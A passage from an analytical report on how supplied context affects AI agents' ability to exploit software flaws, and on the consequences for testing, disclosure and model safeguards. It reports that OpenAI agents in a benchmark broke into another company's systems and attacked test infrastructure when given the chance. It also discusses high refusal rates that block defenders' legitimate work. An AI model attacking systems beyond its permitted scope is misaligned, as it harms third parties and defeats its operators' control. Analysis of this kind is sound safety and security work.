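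Agents with the same material can also differ in what they do after a crash. On a task involving the data library Apache Arrow, Codex, Claude and Kimi all produced the same type of crash. Claude decided that the flaw only let an attacker read memory, and Kimi couldn't find anything useful to overwrite. Codex kept changing the structure of its input until it could overwrite memory, then completed an exploit. All three agents had the unpatched and patched versions of the program, so a more precise location for the flaw wouldn't have helped Claude or Kimi much.

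Working longer isn't enough to produce an exploit. Kimi called its model an average of 487 times per task, compared with 286 for Codex and 116 for Claude, but completed no exploits in the main evaluation. On a task involving the PDF software Poppler, Kimi investigated font-handling code that the target never runs on ordinary input, while Codex exploited a fault elsewhere in the same program.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar benefit from reasoning on their 100 web flaws. After they had selected the relevant functions, they added guided reasoning and feedback on failed attempts:

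| Stage | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description, patch and changed files | 21% | 34% |
| Relevant functions added | 38% | 54% |
| Guided reasoning and feedback added | 68% | 72% |

The last stage, guided reasoning, added 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and 18 for DeepSeek-R1, narrowing the gap between them from 16 points to four. DeepSeek-R1 probably gained less in part because it already reasoned at length before answering. For GPT-4o, guided reasoning added more than the selected functions had, but this doesn't show that reasoning is generally more valuable than code. The researchers added the code first, and guided reasoning might have helped much less if the prompt had still lacked the route to the flaw.

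The two kinds of help also overlap. With feedback, a model learns whether its last attempt worked, which is new information about the target, and it gets another try. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning alone.

### Whether stronger models need less context

A stronger model might need less context because it can work out more for itself, or it might gain more from context because it can do more with it, and there is evidence for both.

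On CyberBinGym, a description slightly helped Kimi and didn't help Codex, although the differences could be due to chance. PoCGen's preparation more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's success rate, but Qwen3.7-Plus did better without it. In the translation experiment, one related sentence added 15 percentage points for CodeBERT but only three for CodeT5+, which scored higher than CodeBERT without context.

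In other experiments, stronger models gained more. In Fang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 exploited most of the flaws when given descriptions, while nine weaker models exploited none. On the web flaws, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did equally well with only a description, but the patch and changed files added 13 percentage points for GPT-4o and 26 for DeepSeek-R1. On BountyBench, full details added at least 55 points for the best of the simpler agents and at most 37.5 for the weakest.

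The formula can account for both patterns. In this invented example, the same hint raises every system's location rate to 90%:

| System | Locates unaided | Completes the later steps | Success without and with the hint | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 2% | 0.2% → 1.8% | 1.6 points | 9.0 |
| Moderate | 30% | 16% | 4.8% → 14.4% | 9.6 points | 3.0 |
| Strong | 50% | 50% | 25% → 45% | 20 points | 1.8 |
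| Very strong | 85% | 80% | 68% → 72% | 4 points | 1.1 |

The ratio falls as the systems improve, because better systems need less help locating flaws. The gain in percentage points rises at first, because a better system can complete more of the attacks that the hint makes possible, then falls once the system can locate most flaws without help. A study that compares a weak model with a moderate one may therefore find that the stronger model gains more, while a study of two very capable models may find the opposite.

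How much added context helps current agents depends on the target. Given a compiled program, Codex recovered 55% of the flaws without a patch or description, so a hint about location could improve its results less than those of a system that recovers almost none. A description could still help even a very strong model when the flaw is in a website's server code, which an outside agent can't inspect.

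## Consequences for security testing, disclosure and misuse prevention

Anyone who commissions a security test has to decide what to tell the testers. Similarly, vendors have to decide which details of a flaw to publish, and AI developers have to decide which requests their models should refuse.

### Choosing what a tester receives

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Testers have the source code in a white-box test, only what an outsider can see in a black-box test, and something in between in a grey-box test, such as an ordinary user account but no code. Conde and colleagues, most of whom work for the testing company Ethiack, point out that testers often work black-box, while some benchmarks assume access to the code.

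A client who wants to find as many flaws as possible should give the testers the code, the documentation, a running copy and any earlier reports. The test may last only days, while an attacker may have months to work out what the client could have told the testers at the start.

A client who wants to know what an outsider could do should give the tester everything an outsider could get, which is usually more than a web address. That includes public manuals, old advisories, the code of any open-source components and, if anyone can download it, the company's app. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Android apps, agents that had only the compiled apps did nearly as well as agents that also had the source, so leaving out the app could make outsiders look much weaker than they are.

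White-box and outsider tests cannot replace each other, because a white-box test may find flaws that no outsider could reach, and an outsider test may find nothing only because the agent ran out of time.

Some testers have reorganised their work around source code. In an article for the training organisation SANS, Ed Skoudis says his team of 16 used to attack a system first and check the code when something looked suspicious. For the past 15 months, some of their projects have started with an AI agent searching the code and then writing exploits under human supervision. He says they now commonly find five critical flaws on the first day, in systems that a skilled person tested the year before. The article promotes a SANS course and gives no counts. The team also started using AI at the same time as it began searching the code first, so the improvement can't be attributed to the code alone.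 Skoudis advises testers to make sure they have the client's permission before uploading source code to a model.

*Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting*, by Brown, reports on more than 1,000 AI penetration tests of customers' systems. White-box tests found seven times as many high-severity and critical flaws as grey-box tests, and needed 15 agent launches per finding instead of 31. Brown is a product marketing manager at Aikido, which sells these tests. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and customers who hand over their code may have larger applications or may be asking for a more thorough test.

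The white-box tests may also have involved more work. Each finding took about half as many launches, so a white-box test that produced more than about twice as many findings of all kinds also used more launches in total. With seven times as many findings, it would have used about 3.4 times as many launches.

Controlled experiments suggest that code access helps by less than this. It roughly doubled the success rate on David and Gervais's tiny programs and raised the number of distinct flaws found in the Android apps from 12 to 17. Brown also describes some serious flaws as invisible without source code. But OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the intended flaws in a test on web applications without seeing any source code, according to *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language news report from kv.by.

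### What a test report should state

Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* shows how easily details about context get lost. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, reached ExploitBench's highest tier on 21 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. In Lee and Brumley's paper, Mythos got beyond V8's sandbox on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two without any nudges, but Mythos took full control on only 18 and GPT-5.5 on one. The nudges in the other runs were automatic messages. The magazine may have used different runs, but a reader can't tell from the article what help the models had.

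A report on an AI security test should therefore state:

- what material the agent received about the target and the flaw, and which version of the software it described
- what else the agent could reach, such as the web, the project's change history or a running copy
- which of that material it used, according to the record of the run
- any hints, reminders or human help during the run
- the model, agent software and reasoning setting, and whether safeguards were on
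- the limits on attempts, time, turns and cost
- how the testers decided that an attack had succeeded
- which systems the agent had permission to attack, and whether it kept to them.

Turn limits can change which model looks best. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that in the company's own runs of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, did better than the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard 300 turns. The gap narrowed with 600 turns.

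In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then set traps around the hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, so testers still need to isolate their agents.

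Conde and colleagues add that reports should give the average and spread over several runs, and the number of distinct flaws found across all of them. An agent that finds a different four flaws in each run may be more useful to a defender than one that always finds the same five. They also recommend recording when the agent found each flaw, because a client can shorten future tests if most flaws turn up early.

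### Defensive uses of generated exploits

A proof of concept (PoC) can confirm that a reported flaw is real. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that nearly half of disclosed CVEs have no PoC or have one that others can't reproduce. They report that the US National Vulnerability Database accepted 14 of their generated PoCs and that Exploit DB, a public archive of exploits, accepted nine. Acceptance shows that the PoCs met the databases' standards, but not that any defender used them. Attackers can also read both databases.

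Confirming that reported flaws are genuine matters more as AI systems produce more reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how two European Union cybersecurity bodies used models from OpenAI and others to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed that 95% were genuine. That rate covers only the flaws they assessed, so the rate for everything the models suggested could be lower.

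A working exploit can also show how serious a flaw is. According to kv.by, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and showed that 30 known ones were more dangerous than previously thought. In the Linux kernel, it reproduced 1,724 flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 166 under comparable conditions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the cost of the kernel work at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit.

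Maintainers could use such results to decide what to fix first, but they shouldn't dismiss a flaw because an AI system failed to exploit it. If both models worked on the same kernel flaws, anyone who dismissed the ones GPT-5.6 Sol failed to exploit would have been wrong about at least 782 of them.

After fixing a flaw, programmers can run the PoC on the new version to check that it no longer works. They can then keep the PoC as a regression test and rerun it after later changes in case the flaw returns. Wijayadi and colleagues suggest that customers could also use AI agents to assess other companies' compiled programs and test temporary protections without source code.

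A blocked PoC shows only that one input no longer works, though, and a patch can stop an attack while breaking something else. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports on Patch the Planet, a project in which OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits help repair open-source software. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 changes that projects had already adopted and found 21 new faults. Sixteen affected how the software worked, and the company says none weakened a security protection. A regression test for the original flaw would probably have missed most of these faults, so programmers also need to run the project's ordinary tests.

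Maintainers may not be able to keep up with the findings. On 25 October 2026, the project's public count was 1,995 findings in 68 open-source projects. Its contributors had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 466 of those patches. The remaining 1,316 findings had no patch.

### Whether detailed advisories help attackers

The case for publishing less about security flaws is based on experiments in which text helped an AI system exploit a flaw, such as Fang and colleagues' test of GPT-4 with and without descriptions of the flaws. One description in Zhao and colleagues' study included a working malicious input, which a vendor could leave out while still telling users to update.

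One reply is that defenders need the details. Users have to know whether their version and settings are affected, and a short summary can mislead them, as it could with the libcurl flaw that existed only in copies built with an Apple component. People who write detection rules need to know what an attack looks like. Defenders also use AI agents to reproduce flaws, so an advisory too vague for an attacker's agent may also be too vague for theirs.

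This reply is convincing for some details but not all. Nearly every defender benefits from knowing the affected versions, the relevant settings and any temporary protection, and an attacker who knows them still has much of the work to do. The exact malicious input saves an attacker the most work, but only some defenders need it, such as those who write detection rules or test the patch. A vendor can share it with them privately or publish it later.

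Another reply is that the patch reveals the flaw anyway. This is largely true for strong agents that only have to trigger a flaw. Codex usually did so with the patched program, and a description didn't measurably help. It is less true for the Linux kernel flaws that Pu and colleagues tested, where the programmers' messages helped even though the agent already had the patch. It doesn't apply to a service that runs only on the vendor's servers, because outsiders never receive the patch. But once the vendor fixes such a service, no unpatched copies remain to attack, so publishing the details does little harm.

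For open-source software, delaying the advisory can even increase the risk to users, because programmers usually publish the fix first. Until the advisory appears, an attacker who watches the project can study the fix while most users don't know they need it.

The evidence therefore supports publishing an advisory as soon as the patch is available, and holding back the PoC for a while. How much this delay is worth depends on how quickly users install the patch. Suppose that half of the remaining unpatched machines update every h days, and that attackers have a working exploit t days after the patch. The average machine is then exposed to the exploit for

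(h / ln 2) × 2^(−t/h) days,

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The table uses invented values, and assumes that publishing every detail gives attackers an exploit after one day, while holding some back delays them until day five.

| Half of the remaining machines update every | All details published | Some details held back |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 13.5 days exposed | 10.2 days exposed |
| 5 days | 6.3 days exposed | 3.6 days exposed |

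Withholding details reduces exposure by about a quarter when users are slow to update, but making updates twice as fast reduces it by more than half, whatever the vendor publishes. With slow updates, secrecy would have to delay the exploit until about day 12 to reduce exposure as much. People who disagree about advisories can therefore agree on faster patching. Quick updates limit how long the details are useful if they help attackers, and are the main protection left if the patch reveals the flaw anyway.

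Organizations could install patches much faster. Wijayadi and colleagues cite research showing that even critical systems can stay unpatched for months or years. Almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, 3% of the secure sites among the web's million most popular were still vulnerable. But the faults that Trail of Bits found show that companies have reasons to test a patch before installing it, so some of the time saved has to come from faster testing.

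### Who holds which material

The owner of closed software can give an AI agent the source code, design documents, build instructions and records of old bugs, which outsiders don't have unless someone leaks or steals them. This gives the owner a large advantage when the software runs only on the owner's servers, because outsiders can do little more than send it requests.

The advantage is smaller when customers receive the program, because a compiled app contains all the logic that runs on the customer's device and agents are getting better at reading it. Skoudis quotes a colleague, Josh Wright, who expected AI models to become meaningfully better at reading compiled apps within six to 12 months. Wijayadi and colleagues' results from later in 2026 show how much the strongest agents can already do. Wright adds that most closed products contain open-source components, so outsiders can search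 the source code of those components.

Attackers and maintainers of open-source software can both read the code, the patches and the public discussion. Maintainers also have some private material, including unpublished bug reports and crashing inputs such as those Google withholds for V8, and they know why the code was written the way it was. But equal access to the code doesn't give attackers and maintainers equal chances, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while maintainers have to repair every serious one.

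Companies that use the software have another kind of context. They know which version is running, which features are switched on and which machines can reach it. They can give an agent this information at the start, while an outside attacker has to discover it. The information can help the agent identify which known flaws need urgent attention, but it can't reveal new flaws in the code.

### Testing whether a model is dangerous

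AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before they decide on safeguards. Attackers will collect every patch, advisory and manual they can find, so the tests should include at least as much. A model that fails with only a web address might succeed once someone gives it the patch. Providing more context also makes a failure more informative, because a model that can't exploit a flaw with the code, the patch and a triggering input is unlikely to do so with less. There are exceptions, such as AutoGPT in CVE-Bench, so testing with several amounts of context is safer.

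OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, sets thresholds for cyber capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two ways a model can reach the top level, Critical. It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

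Both conditions describe a model that needs very little supplied context. A high score on known flaws can't show that a model meets either condition, although a low score would be strong evidence that it doesn't. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where models normally receive a description of the flaw and the patch. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it also tested the model on 20 V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws in that test. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber one level lower, at High. According to kv.by, GPT-6 Cyber is also rated Critical.

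Irregular's outside assessment was slightly more cautious. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities Irregular observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The two companies may have used different standards for a well-protected system. Their results would be easier to compare if they clearly described each target's defences and what information the model had about them.

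Such results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

### What a public user can obtain

Developers often run capability tests with safeguards switched off because they want to know what the model could do if the safeguards failed. The results don't show what an ordinary customer would get. OpenAI measured the difference with a set of requests for advanced attack work, such as combining several flaws into one exploit or getting around a login:

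| Model and type of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, security access (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, advanced security access (Daybreak Red) | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, advanced security access (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

These percentages measure how often a model responded to the request, not how often its exploit worked. Wijayadi and colleagues' success rates do measure how often exploits worked, but only with the safeguards off. To estimate the risk from public users, an evaluator needs to test the same tasks with the safeguards on, including attempts by people trying to defeat them.

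OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to get past its refusals on cyber topics, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would still succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, however, and according to OpenAI's system card, its tests of this kind leave out the classifiers, separate programs that screen requests in the public product. An ordinary user would therefore face further obstacles.

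### Trusted-access programmes

Developers also place fewer restrictions on people they have vetted. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue removes the screening programs from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and is meant for tasks like code review, finding flaws and checking patches. The model itself still refuses many requests, which is why Blue barely changed the completion rate in the table. Red provides models trained for authorised vulnerability research and exploit development.

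Applicants to either tier must verify their identity and sign legal declarations. OpenAI monitors their activity and restricts them to approved uses. Since September 2026 it has also required individual users to have hardware security keys. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newest Red model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. At first, only some approved Red members could use the model.

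Access is spreading to organisations that might not otherwise get it. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. OpenAI has also given access to NATO and to the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Anthropic first offered Mythos to selected partners through its Glasswing programme. According to SANS, the partners included Apple, Microsoft and the maintainers of the Linux kernel. Such programmes give large vendors and maintainers a chance to repair their software before a model becomes widely available.

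### Restricting requests that combine a known flaw with target code

A developer could go further and refuse any request from an ordinary user that supplies the target's code and asks for an exploit of a known vulnerability. Such context can make attacks much more successful, as details of the flaw did on BountyBench. The danger is greatest soon after a patch appears, when many users haven't installed it. Google has already found a system that turns patches into attacks automatically. The rule would still let people ask for a general review of their code, and professionals who need exploits could apply for trusted access.

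The main objection to filtering these requests is that defenders make them too. A maintainer who wants a regression test supplies the CVE, the patch and the code, and so does an attacker who wants to break into unpatched systems. Suppose 1% of such requests come from attackers, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it would block 90 from attackers and 990 from legitimate users. These figures are invented, but they show that a fairly accurate filter can block many more legitimate requests than malicious ones when most users are honest. Even so, one successful attack may do more harm than many refusals.

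Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and that Astra's safeguards may interrupt long tasks that don't appear to involve security. Skoudis tells testers to keep their tools compatible with several models, partly because a model may start refusing requests it used to accept. Vetting helps, but a volunteer who maintains a small project may not have the time or paperwork to apply.

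Restrictions also help less if attackers can use other models. The Vanguard USA reports complaints from researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. How serious this is depends on how capable those models are. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, triggered most of the flaws in Wijayadi and colleagues' main test but completed no exploits. In late 2026, restricting the strongest models could therefore still deny attackers a capability they couldn't easily get elsewhere, at least for memory flaws in compiled programs. That will change if open-weight models catch up.

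The rule would also miss the danger that the Critical threshold describes, because a model that finds flaws itself doesn't need anyone to supply a CVE. Agents also gather much of their context as they work, so checking only the first request would miss most of the relevant context. OpenAI says its safeguards are now better at taking account of context from other conversations.

A narrower rule would restrict what the model produces instead of what users can supply. Many defensive tasks need only an explanation, a list of affected versions or an input that crashes a test copy of the software. Turning a crash into control of the program is still the hardest step for most agents, and it is the step an attacker most needs. An AI developer could allow requests for the defensive outputs and reserve working exploits for vetted users.

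OpenAI's two tiers already work roughly like this. kv.by reports that Astra with Blue access refused every task in a test of writing exploits for known flaws in installed programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them.

The narrower rule also has drawbacks. For many web flaws, the input that proves the flaw is already most of the attack, so there is no clear line between proof and exploit. Testers sometimes need a full exploit to show how serious a problem is, as with the 30 Firefox flaws whose severity was underrated. Those testers would still need quick approval, ideally before attackers have finished studying the patch.
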